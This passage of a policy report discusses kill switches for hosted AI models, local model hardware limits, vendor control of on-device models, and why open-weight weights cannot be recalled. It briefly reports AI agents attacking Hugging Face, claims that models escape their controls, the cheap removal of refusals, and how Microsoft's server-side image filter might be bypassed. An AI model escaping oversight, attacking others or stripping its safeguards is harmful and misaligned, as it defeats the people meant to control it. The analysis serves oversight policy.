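Six weeks after the shutdown, members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make such switches compulsory and let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One sponsor, Ted Lieu, argued that models' ability to escape their controls grows with their other abilities (Rep. Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). The case for a switch is strongest when a hosted model is attacking other companies, because each hour of delay can mean more victims.

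The June order shows how a government can misuse the same power, or at least use it without explaining itself. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but called the letter "standardless". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic, which encouraged suspicion that the order was a punishment. The government also made OpenAI preview its GPT-5.6 models for officials before their wider release, which is evidence against that suspicion. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the administration's voluntary testing scheme, a remark that makes it difficult to call the scheme voluntary.

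A company can also abuse its switch by cutting off a rival or a customer it dislikes, and the customer's only protection may be its contract. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats a built-in switch itself as the danger. That worry has some force because anyone who gained control of the switch could stop every service that relied on the model.

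Lieu had already signed a letter with three other House members, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on June 18. They asked Lutnick for his evidence, his criteria for restoring access, and whether open-weight models with the same ability remained unrestricted. Lieu can support a shutdown switch and still object to how Lutnick used one. Because an emergency may leave no time for a hearing, a law could allow an immediate order that expires within days unless the government defends it before a judge. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 by negotiating with the department that had ordered the shutdown.

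## What language models can do on phones, laptops and home servers

Anyone who worries about losing access to a hosted model can run one at home or at work, provided the model fits the machine. Two rules of thumb mostly decide whether it does. The first gives the memory a model needs:

*memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8*

A model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each takes up about 4 GB, which many laptops and some phones can spare. It also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so a model that handles short questions may run out of memory on a long document.

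The second rule gives a ceiling on speed:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from memory each second. To produce a token, the processor has to read every weight it uses, and on personal devices this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can therefore produce at most 25 tokens a second with the 4 GB model. This is roughly 19 English words a second, which is faster than most people read.

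Actual speeds are lower than memory bandwidth allows. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured 17 tokens a second for an uncompressed model with half a billion parameters on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes about 1 GB, so the phone was reading some 17 GB of weights a second, well below what its memory can deliver. Phones also slow down when they get hot. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of models on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, lists heat, battery capacity and memory bandwidth as limits.

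### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the strongest recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which have most of their weights divided into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. All the weights have to be in memory, but the processor reads only the active ones. A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, needs about 500 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, but the processor reads about 25 GB per token.

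The table applies both rules at 4 bits per weight. The faster machine has the bandwidth of Apple's M4 Max, a chip in expensive laptops and desktops.

| Model | Memory needed | Read per token | Ceiling at 100 GB/s | Ceiling at 546 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, all active | 4 GB | 4 GB | 25 tokens/s | 137 tokens/s |
| 31 billion, 3 billion active | 15.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 67 tokens/s | 364 tokens/s |
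| 1 trillion, 49 billion active | 500 GB | 24.5 GB | 4 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s |

The last row is hypothetical because neither machine would have 500 GB of memory. A computer can read weights from disk when they do not fit in memory, but this is many times slower.

Using only some of a model's weights for each token lowers its quality somewhat. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 32B, which uses all its weights for each token, and Qwen3 30B-A3B, which is nearly the same size but uses about a tenth of its weights. In figures collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the first scored 66.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 62 per cent. A home user may accept a loss of about five points for a model that can run up to ten times as fast.

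### Quantisation and distillation

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits, and going from 16 to 4 cuts the memory a model needs to a quarter and quadruples its maximum possible speed. Quantisation is close to essential on phones. Guégain and Coignion (2026), in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, tested six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, each at 2, 4 and 6 bits, on a Pixel 8 and an iPhone 14. The 16-bit versions did not fit on the phones, and one 4-billion-parameter model could not finish its answers on the iPhone even at 6 bits.

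Models quantised to 4 bits used the least energy per token on both phones, so compressing them further reduced accuracy without saving battery. In *Generative AI at the Edge*, Reddi describes the loss of quality at 8 and 4 bits as minimal. The loss may be greater for the smallest models, since earlier work that Guégain and Coignion cite found that larger models lose less accuracy from quantisation. The rounding method also affects accuracy. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), a comparison of local and hosted models, DeepSeek V3.2 passed 67 per cent of the tests in one 4-bit format and 61 per cent in another.

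Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Reddi's example is DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97 per cent of the language understanding of its parent, BERT, with about 40 per cent fewer parameters. BERT analyses text rather than writing it, so the figure is a poor guide to chatbots. In a more recent example from Epoch AI's table, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on the science questions, and a version that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its much larger R1 model scored 62 per cent. A distilled 14-billion-parameter model scored only 48 per cent, well below the distilled 32-billion-parameter model.

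### How far local models trail the best hosted ones

Reports of a narrow gap between open and closed models usually concern open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, these figures probably understate the gap, because closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that such comparisons use simple standard setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to work with.

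Hacking ability matters more for misuse, and the gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider there. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, matched closed models released four months earlier on the separate tasks. In the network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer such simulations.

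CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at the time. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own hacking index. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not necessarily mean that the gap has grown since July. Models half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

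Few people could run these models at home. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need 1.4 TB of memory, nearly three times as much as the largest desktop in the *System Dynamics* comparison has.

The best measurement of models that fit a home computer is from August 2025. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming graphics card priced under $2,500 matched the best hosted models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on a combined index of intelligence, against 52 for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. But GPT-5, released a few days after that Qwen model, scored 69. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

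One newer score suggests that the lag had not shrunk much by early 2026. In February, Alibaba offered a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, which would fit the same graphics card at 4 bits. It scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 147 for OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, and about 157 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best hosted model that month. This is only one model, its score has a wide margin of error, and the hosted version may have had advantages that a home copy would lack.

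Phones lag further, but nobody seems to have measured by how many months. Phone models have a few billion parameters at most, and very small ones fail often. The half-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues ran on the Pixel solved 42 per cent of a set of school maths problems. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) tested nine models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,085 multiple-choice tasks, such as extracting email addresses or sorting messages by urgency. Their scores ranged from 30 to 76 per cent. Further training on similar tasks raised the best model's accuracy by 27 points, though the test had only 108 questions. A small model trained for one narrow job can therefore do that job much better than its general scores suggest.

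### How much everyday work they can handle

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many ordinary requests local models can handle by putting about a million questions to more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters each. Roughly half the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT prompts, a separate model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as success. Answers to the other questions had to be correct.

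The share of questions that local models could handle rose from 23.2 per cent with 2023 models to 71.3 per cent with 2025 models. Individual 2025 models ranged from 49.6 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model to 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. That model needs about 60 GB of memory at 4-bit precision, so it requires a well-equipped machine.

The study's headline figure of 88.7 per cent is higher, but it assumes that someone always picks the local model that will do best on each question. With more than 20 models to choose from, some successes on multiple-choice questions must be lucky guesses. The same method put the local models ahead of the best choice among GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the four question sets, which is hard to believe as a measure of ability. The figures for single models better indicate what one person would get. All the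 main results concern single questions, whereas programming agents have to get many steps right in a row.

A small model can improve its answers by taking longer. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. The model got 78.8 per cent right when it answered directly, in about 10 seconds on average, and 86.2 per cent when it reasoned step by step first, which took 81 seconds. After being trained to predict which of its answers were wrong and to reason only about those, it got 85.7 per cent right in 33 seconds. These times are for a data-centre graphics card, and a laptop would probably take longer.

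Much larger models can also run on an expensive desktop computer, though slowly. The *System Dynamics* comparison used an Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory and tested models on extracting cause-and-effect diagrams from text and discussing them. The best local model was Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. It ran at 3 bits per weight, probably because 4 bits would have filled nearly all the memory. It passed 76 per cent of the tests and took 150 seconds per request. Three hosted models passed 83 to 89 per cent and took 17 to 51 seconds per request. The fastest and most accurate of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the previous year.

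### The machine as a rate limit

Generation speed limits how many answers a local model can produce. At 25 tokens a second, one device running continuously could write about 4,300 answers of 500 tokens each in a day. A million such answers would take about 231 days.

The GTG-1002 espionage group often sent Claude several requests a second. At three requests a second and 500 tokens per answer, it would have needed about 60 devices generating roughly 25 tokens a second each, all running a model much weaker than Claude. Generation speed matters less to someone who wants a single answer, such as a working piece of attack code. That person is limited mainly by what the model can do.

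Batching raises the cap because a processor can read the active weights once and use them for several requests. Handling one request at a time, it reads all the active weights to produce a single token, but with 16 requests together, the same read can produce 16 tokens. Ideally, this would cut 231 days to about 14. In practice the gain is smaller, because each request needs its own working memory and the arithmetic eventually becomes the bottleneck, sooner on a laptop than on a data-centre chip. Guégain and Coignion found that a server handling one request at a time used 5.4 times as much energy per token as the same server handling 100 together.

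Renting servers removes most of the remaining limit on output. At 25 tokens a second each, 231 rented machines would finish the million answers in a day, and a data-centre chip with batching is much faster. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one simulated network attack. A home device writing 25 tokens a second would take 46 days to produce that many, although most of an agent's tokens are text it reads, which goes faster. At DeepSeek's advertised prices, the same run with its V4-Pro model cost about $1.19. People who rent servers give up some of the independence of local use, because the server company knows who is paying and can switch the machines off.

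### Why people run models locally

Privacy is the most common reason in this research for running a model locally. European law restricts the transfer of health data outside the EU, and the American Bar Association requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer puts confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. A contract with a hosted provider can cover such data, but Alkiek and colleagues point out that it takes legal review, IT staff and a budget for each query, which a small rural hospital may not have. A local model needs no such contract because the text stays on the organisation's own machines, although other software there may still expose it. Keeping the text local also prevents the provider from monitoring use, whether the user is a hospital or a criminal.

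Cost is a more complicated reason to run a model locally. Alkiek and colleagues put the price of a leading hosted model at $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. At that price, a $2,500 computer would pay for itself after 50 million tokens, or 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each, ignoring electricity. But a small local model is comparable to small hosted models, which cost far less. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the computer would have to produce 2.5 billion tokens, which takes more than three years at 25 tokens a second. Hosted prices also keep falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops five- to tenfold each year.

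Saving energy is a weaker argument for running models locally. Guégain and Coignion found that phones used on average three times as much energy per token as a server that ran the same models and batched requests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated that sending easy questions to small local models would use 60 to 80 per cent less energy than sending every question to a large hosted one. The findings are compatible because most of that saving comes from using a smaller model, which a provider could also run on its own servers.

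Local models avoid the delay of sending text over a network. This helps with short, frequent tasks such as live translation, but on the Mac Studio the time spent computing far outweighed any network delay. Some users want a model that nobody can withdraw, and others have no reliable connection. One of Reddi's examples is an operating theatre without internet access, where a device might summarise what a surgeon sees.

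## On-device assistants that the vendor can still update

Many people have a language model on their device without having chosen one, because it came with their phone, browser or PC. The company that put it there can replace it. Apple, Google and Microsoft all distribute models this way, but they keep different amounts of control over the people and apps that use the models.

### Apple's Foundation Models

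Apple builds its models into the operating systems of its phones, tablets and computers. In June 2026 it introduced a third generation, developed with Google, which includes two on-device models with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model would fill 10 GB, more memory than most phones can spare. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, alongside the user's photos and apps, and copies only 1 to 4 billion parameters into working memory at a time. Flash is too slow for the model to switch experts for every token, as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model can, so it picks a set for the whole prompt and revises it only occasionally.

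New versions of Apple's on-device model arrive with operating system updates. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer confirmed that an app cannot stay on an old version or check which one it is using. Apple advises developers to rerun their own tests after each update. *Our Own Jev* describes a model run in-house to avoid this kind of change.

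Apple also uses separate filter models, tuned to particular languages. Developers can choose a looser setting for some tasks but not others. In August 2026 a developer complained in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the filter rejected data containing the name of the snooker player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. In 2025 developers complained in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that it rejected mainstream political news and any article about a death. Apple replied that its team was investigating. Apple has to deliver any correction to each device.

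Developers who use the model agree to follow Apple's acceptable use requirements and maintain "reasonable guardrails" of their own, under a licence clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. Some developers fine-tune the model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights. Apple's (2025) licence covers only adapters that serve a permitted purpose, and developers must keep them compatible with the current model or risk their app failing on the current operating system. Apple can also reject an app from its App Store.

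Users also accept terms that let Apple change or disable any of its AI features without notice and end the access of anyone who breaks the rules. It is hard to see how Apple would enforce those rules against someone whose prompts never leave the phone. Apple does not cap total use of the on-device model, as an Apple employee explained in *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, although the operating system may slow or cancel an app's background requests. The features that 9to5Mac listed in September 2026 as facing usage limits all rely on models that run on servers.

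### Gemini Nano in Android and Chrome

Gemini Nano is Google's model for personal devices. On Android phones, a system service called AICore stores the model, applies Google's safety features and runs requests from apps. AICore has no direct internet connection, so a separate Google component, whose code is public, downloads new models for it.

On desktop computers, Chrome downloads Gemini Nano when a website or browser feature first needs it. Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor to choose a suitable version, such as one with 4 billion or 2 billion parameters (Google, *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, 2025). Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts, downloads the whole file in the background and switches models without restarting. Websites can't look up the version, but users can find it on an internal Chrome page.

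Chrome can also delete the model, even while someone is using it. It does so when disk space runs low, when an employer's policy disables the feature, or when the computer has not met Google's conditions for 30 days. Those conditions may include using the AI features.

Chrome's on-device AI model takes up about 4 GB, and That Privacy Guy objects in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome installs it without asking for consent. If a user deletes the file, Chrome downloads it again. In February 2026 Google began rolling out a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads and updates, although Android Authority found that some users did not have it. Users who have the setting can refuse Google's updates, but only by giving up the model.

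Google asks developers to acknowledge its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, but a website does not have to pass a review like the App Store's. Prompts normally stay on the computer. Chrome's scam detection is a partial exception. Gemini Nano reads a suspicious page locally and extracts signs of fraud, which Chrome sends to Google's Safe Browsing service for a final verdict.

### Microsoft's Phi Silica

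Microsoft includes a small language model called Phi Silica in Windows on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip designed for AI. Windows Update automatically installed the April 2026 version for Intel machines, replacing the previous one, according to Microsoft's *KB5090934* (2026). A PC needs the latest general Windows update first, so a machine that has fallen behind does not get the new model. On other PCs with a suitable graphics card, the model downloads on demand and the user can remove it.

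Phi Silica's filters check prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can make them stricter or looser, but according to Microsoft's *Content moderation*, the model never returns content rated at the highest severity. None of the categories covers fraud or hacking, which led to many of the bans that Anthropic and OpenAI have described. This omission may be reasonable for a model that can handle only about 3,500 tokens at a time.

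Developers have needed an access token from Microsoft for their apps to use Phi Silica, so the company can refuse an app. Microsoft's *Windows AI API troubleshooting* says experimental releases do not require the token.

According to its *Phi Silica transparency note*, Microsoft receives no prompts or answers during inference. The company advises developers to track how often the filters block something, to log prompts only with the user's informed consent, and to build a "kill switch" into their apps in case a safety problem appears. Developers, some of whom may work alone with no reviewers, are therefore left with much of the work that a hosted provider would do.

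| | Apple's on-device models | Gemini Nano in Chrome | Phi Silica on Copilot+ PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs the weights | Apple, with the operating system | Chrome, on first use | Microsoft, through Windows |
| How updates arrive | Operating system updates | Check at each browser start | Windows Update |
| Control over apps | Licence and App Store review | Policy on prohibited uses | Access token |
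| What the vendor receives | No prompts from on-device use | Signs of fraud from scam detection | No prompts or answers |

All three vendors can replace the weights, change the filters, withdraw a feature or block an app. But without a record of what people ask, they would rarely know whom to cut off, and they have to learn about many of the model's mistakes from other people.

### The news summaries that Apple withdrew

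In late 2024 iPhones began using an on-device model to condense a stack of notifications into a line or two. The summary appeared under the news app's own icon, so a reader could easily take it for the publisher's words. The feature reached the UK in the second week of December. On December 13 the BBC reported that it had complained to Apple because a summary of its notifications included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the US insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this.

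More false summaries followed, including a claim, before the final was played, that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship. In early January 2025, Apple promised an update that would make it clearer when a notification was a summary. On January 16, it turned off summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's next software update. Apple released the public version on January 27.

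Apple took 34 days from the BBC's report to produce a test version without the summaries and 45 days to offer it to everyone, whereas OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. The comparison is a little unfair to on-device models, because Apple spent much of that time on a milder remedy before deciding on a pause. Even after that decision, the update took 11 days to go from testers to the public, and each user then had to install it. In the meantime, users could turn the summaries off in the phone's settings, but only those who knew about the problem had a reason to.

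Apple brought news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users had to opt in, and Apple warned them that summarising could change a headline's meaning. A hosted provider that kept its model's outputs could have sampled the summaries for errors itself. Apple had chosen not to collect people's notifications, and avoiding that collection is a good reason to run such a feature on the phone.

### How long an update takes to reach people

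A second delay follows the release of a fix, while devices install it. If *N* devices received a faulty model and a share *p* of them have installed the replacement, *N* × (1 − *p*) still run the old one. With 100 million devices and 60 per cent updated after 30 days, 40 million still have the fault. If the installations were spread evenly over the month, the average device would have run the old model for 21 of the 30 days.

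These figures are invented, and good ones for on-device models are scarce. tianpan.co's *The On-Device LLM Problem Nobody Talks About* estimates that half of a typical mobile app's users update within a week and 80 per cent within a month, but it gives no source. At that rate, 20 million of the 100 million devices would still have the fault after a month. Apple has published a firmer figure for iOS, reporting that 76 per cent of iPhones introduced in the previous four years were using iOS 18 on January 21, 2025, four months after its release. iOS 18 was a major new version, which people may put off for longer than a small fix, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly iOS 18.3 spread.

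How soon an update reaches users depends partly on how it is delivered. Chrome can replace its model without replacing the browser, and most people open their browser often. Apple's model waits for an operating system update, which usually means restarting the phone. Delivering a model and its adapters separately is risky, however, because an adapter made for one version of the model may produce wrong answers with the next without an error message. Chrome avoids this by requiring new adapters whenever the main model changes.

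The benefit of an update also depends on who fails to install it. False news summaries harm ordinary users, so a fix that reaches 90 per cent of phones removes about 90 per cent of the harm. But people who misuse a model have a reason to refuse an update that restricts it, so the 10 per cent who keep the old version could include nearly everyone the vendor was trying to stop. A device that stays offline keeps its old model and filters, and the vendor can't change or disable them.

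### Local generation with a check on a server

Microsoft has kept much tighter control over two of its other on-device features, the image generators for Copilot+ PCs in the Windows apps Paint and Photos. Paint uses what Microsoft calls a "hybrid approach", in which the PC generates the image and a server applies the safety filter. A vendor could build a text assistant the same way.

The software engineer Xusheng Li worked out the steps by reverse-engineering the apps, and CyberInsider reported his findings in August 2026. Before Paint generates a picture, it sends the user's prompt and chosen style to Microsoft. If the server accepts the request, it returns a revised prompt and an identification number unique to that picture. The PC then generates the picture and embeds the number in its pixels as an invisible watermark. Turning off Paint's visible AI logo does not remove this watermark.

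Paint also attaches a signed record of the picture's origin. To get the signature, it uploads the finished picture to Microsoft, according to *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, a commentary on Li's work. A server has to sign the record because the signature is convincing only if Microsoft alone holds the key. If every PC had a copy, someone would probably extract it and sign forgeries. Microsoft says it does not store the pictures.

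This design restores most of a hosted provider's powers, even though the computing is local. Microsoft collects prompts and device and user identifiers, and it can change the server's filter for everyone at once. Users must sign in with a Microsoft account, and repeated attempts to make harmful pictures can lead to suspension. Microsoft could also cap how many pictures each account makes, but it has chosen not to in Paint. It also made the AI features in Photos temporarily unavailable in South Korea while it adapted them to local requirements.

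Phi Silica filters text on the PC, so the same commentary goes too far when it claims that every consumer vendor uses cloud governance for its on-device models. It argues more persuasively that a company might prefer to filter on a server because new ways of evading filters appear constantly, and the company can update a filter on a server to keep up with them.

Paint's AI features stop working without an internet connection, even though the model weights and the chip that runs them are inside the PC. A fault on Microsoft's side could have the same effect. People who wanted local generation for its privacy or reliability therefore get little of either. Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* that Paint discards the finished picture if it cannot add the watermark, whereas Photos logs an error and delivers the picture anyway.

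The check works only as long as people use Microsoft's apps as intended. Paint enforces it with code on the user's own PC. Microsoft had encrypted three of the four model files that Li found there, but he was able to examine all four. Someone with his skills might be able to run the models in other software and skip the server, unless the PC's hardware protected the files. Most people would not need to do this, because Microsoft built the image features in Photos partly from open-source models, and anyone can download similar models and run them without contacting Microsoft.

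## Why a published open-weight model cannot be recalled

When a vendor ships a faulty on-device model, it can send out a replacement, and most devices will eventually install it. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such way to replace the copies people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. OpenAI could undo the April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. People download gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

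### From the first upload to the last copy

A developer has the most control over a model before anyone can download it. The developer can test the model, give a small group early access, or offer it only through an API while watching how people use it. It can then change its plans or cancel the release. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous a hostile user could make it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such pre-release testing.

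According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, did about as well. A developer can cite such results to argue that its release adds little to what people already have. But nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so each release raises the baseline for judging the next one. Many small increases in risk could still add up to a large one.

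After uploading the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer still controls the download page and can delete the file, replace it with a corrected version, or require people to register first. The site can also remove the model on its own initiative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such removals a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although determined ones can look for a copy elsewhere.

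People may already have copied the file to other sites. The developer has to find those sites before it can ask them to delete it. Quantised copies are harder to find because rounding the weights changes the file's hash, so a site that searches for the original's hash will miss a 4-bit version that a volunteer made for home computers.

Fine-tuned descendants often have a different name and a different publisher. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper from the networking company Cisco, points out that NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family and others on Meta's Llama. If Alibaba deleted every Qwen model from its pages, the Nemotron models would still work. Cisco has released a toolkit that looks for such relationships by comparing the structure and weights of two models. It can help with published models, but not with those on private machines.

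The developer has no control over a copy on a company server, a backup disk or a laptop that never goes online. It usually does not know that the copy exists, and even if it did, only someone with access to the machine could delete the file.

A recall would have to reach almost everyone, because any remaining holder can upload the file again. Suppose 1,000 people each have a copy, and each has a 99 per cent chance of complying with a request to delete it. On average, ten people would keep their copies. The chance that all 1,000 comply is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. These figures are invented, and real compliance would probably be much lower, since many holders would never hear of the request.

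The developer can learn about some misuse indirectly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests watching for abuse of similar hosted models, checking public models derived from the original, and sharing warnings with other companies. It concedes that these measures still leave a gap in what developers can see. They may reveal a new kind of fraud, but a developer that identified the fraudster could not cut off their access by closing an account.

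### Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. In 2025 Google also ran Gemma on its own servers and offered access through an API and AI Studio, a website for developers. At a Senate hearing on October 29, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained that Gemma had generated a false accusation of child rape against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck.

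The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a false answer from Gemma. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, the model had described a made-up allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. Her campaign was in 1998. Blackburn told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

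Google responded on the night of Friday, October 31, saying it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio and had never intended the model for consumers (Dataconomy, *Google pulls Gemma AI after senator says it fabricated a rape story*, 2025). The company removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to developers through the API.

Google had removed Gemma only from the AI Studio website. It chose not to switch off the API, and it could not recall the weights that people had already downloaded. In a second letter on November 19, Blackburn (2025) objected that developers had built those weights into hundreds of applications and that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing to stop them. She was right about the downloaded copies, but her claim that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma is less convincing. Download counts usually include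 repeated downloads by the same person and by automated systems, so the number of people was probably much smaller.

Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem and released Gemma without the necessary safeguards. Her argument has some force, because Google could have trained Gemma more thoroughly to avoid accusing real people of crimes, and that training would have carried over to downloaded copies. But Gemini may also have done better because it is larger, or because Google's servers add filters and search results. People who download Gemma's weights get none of these advantages.

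Withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio probably did some good, since AI Studio was the easiest way for someone without technical skills to try it. Blackburn demanded that Google shut its models down completely, but the company could do that only on its own servers.

### What revoking a licence does

A developer that has no access to a copy of its model may still be able to make using that copy unlawful. Open-weight models come with licences that set out what people may do with the weights, and these licences differ in whether the developer can withdraw permission.

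| Licence | Can the developer end it? | What the user must then do | Right to restrict use remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gemma terms | Yes, if the user breaks them | Delete all copies and stop using and sharing them | Yes |
| Llama community licences | Yes, if the user breaks them | Delete the model and stop using it | No |
| Apache 2.0 | No, provided the user follows its conditions | Nothing | No |

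Google's earlier Gemma terms reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if Google reasonably believed that someone was breaking the terms. Google could easily do this on its own servers, but it has no technical means of doing it on someone's laptop, because the weights are only numbers and a program such as llama.cpp loads them without contacting Google.

Meta's licences for its Llama models have a similar weakness even without the remote clause, because a right to end a licence works best against people who generally obey the law. If a bank used Llama in a way that Meta forbids, its lawyers would probably tell it to stop as soon as Meta wrote to them. To stop a fraud ring, Meta would have to discover what it was doing, identify its members, and sue them in a country whose courts could reach them. Even then, Meta would depend on the defendants or the police to delete the files.

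The legal right may itself be uncertain, because training produces the weights largely automatically and it is unsettled whether copyright protects the result. Without copyright, a licence would bind people mainly as a contract, and someone who got the model from another site might never have agreed to it. A company can also break a licence by accident. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) warns that some open-weight licences are restrictive, and a company that does not know its model's ancestry may not know which terms apply.

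Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, grants copyright permission permanently. The main exception is that users lose their patent rights under the licence if they sue over patents in the licensed work. When Google adopted it for Gemma 4 in 2026, it gave up little practical power over people who misuse the model and removed a real worry for companies building products on it.

The permission covers only what the developer has already released. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for models whose data and training methods are also public, warns that a developer can release its next version under stricter terms or keep it private. An organisation could keep using and fine-tuning the old version, but it could not rebuild the model with different data, so development might reach a "dead end".

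### The missing patch

The refusals a developer trains into a model offer limited protection after publication, because users can remove them "quickly and cheaply", according to the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers are trying to train models that resist this, with limited success so far. A flaw found later is a separate problem, and it also affects users who leave the safeguards alone.

When researchers find a security flaw in a web browser, its maker can usually send a patch to every connected copy. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do that, or even warn everyone affected, because people often download models anonymously and pass on copies. Someone using a quantised copy of a fine-tuned version may not recognise the original model's name in a warning.

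On October 16, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance that Microsoft, Scovetta's employer, had written with the chipmaker NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the guidance's warning that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once organisations hold the weights. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories, such as cybersecurity and data protection, and 30 narrower types.

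The guidance advises companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. The publisher signs a hash of the model file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that their copy is identical. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording a missing signature as an unresolved risk. A valid signature does not show that the model is safe, because if the publisher signed a flawed model, every unaltered copy would pass the check.

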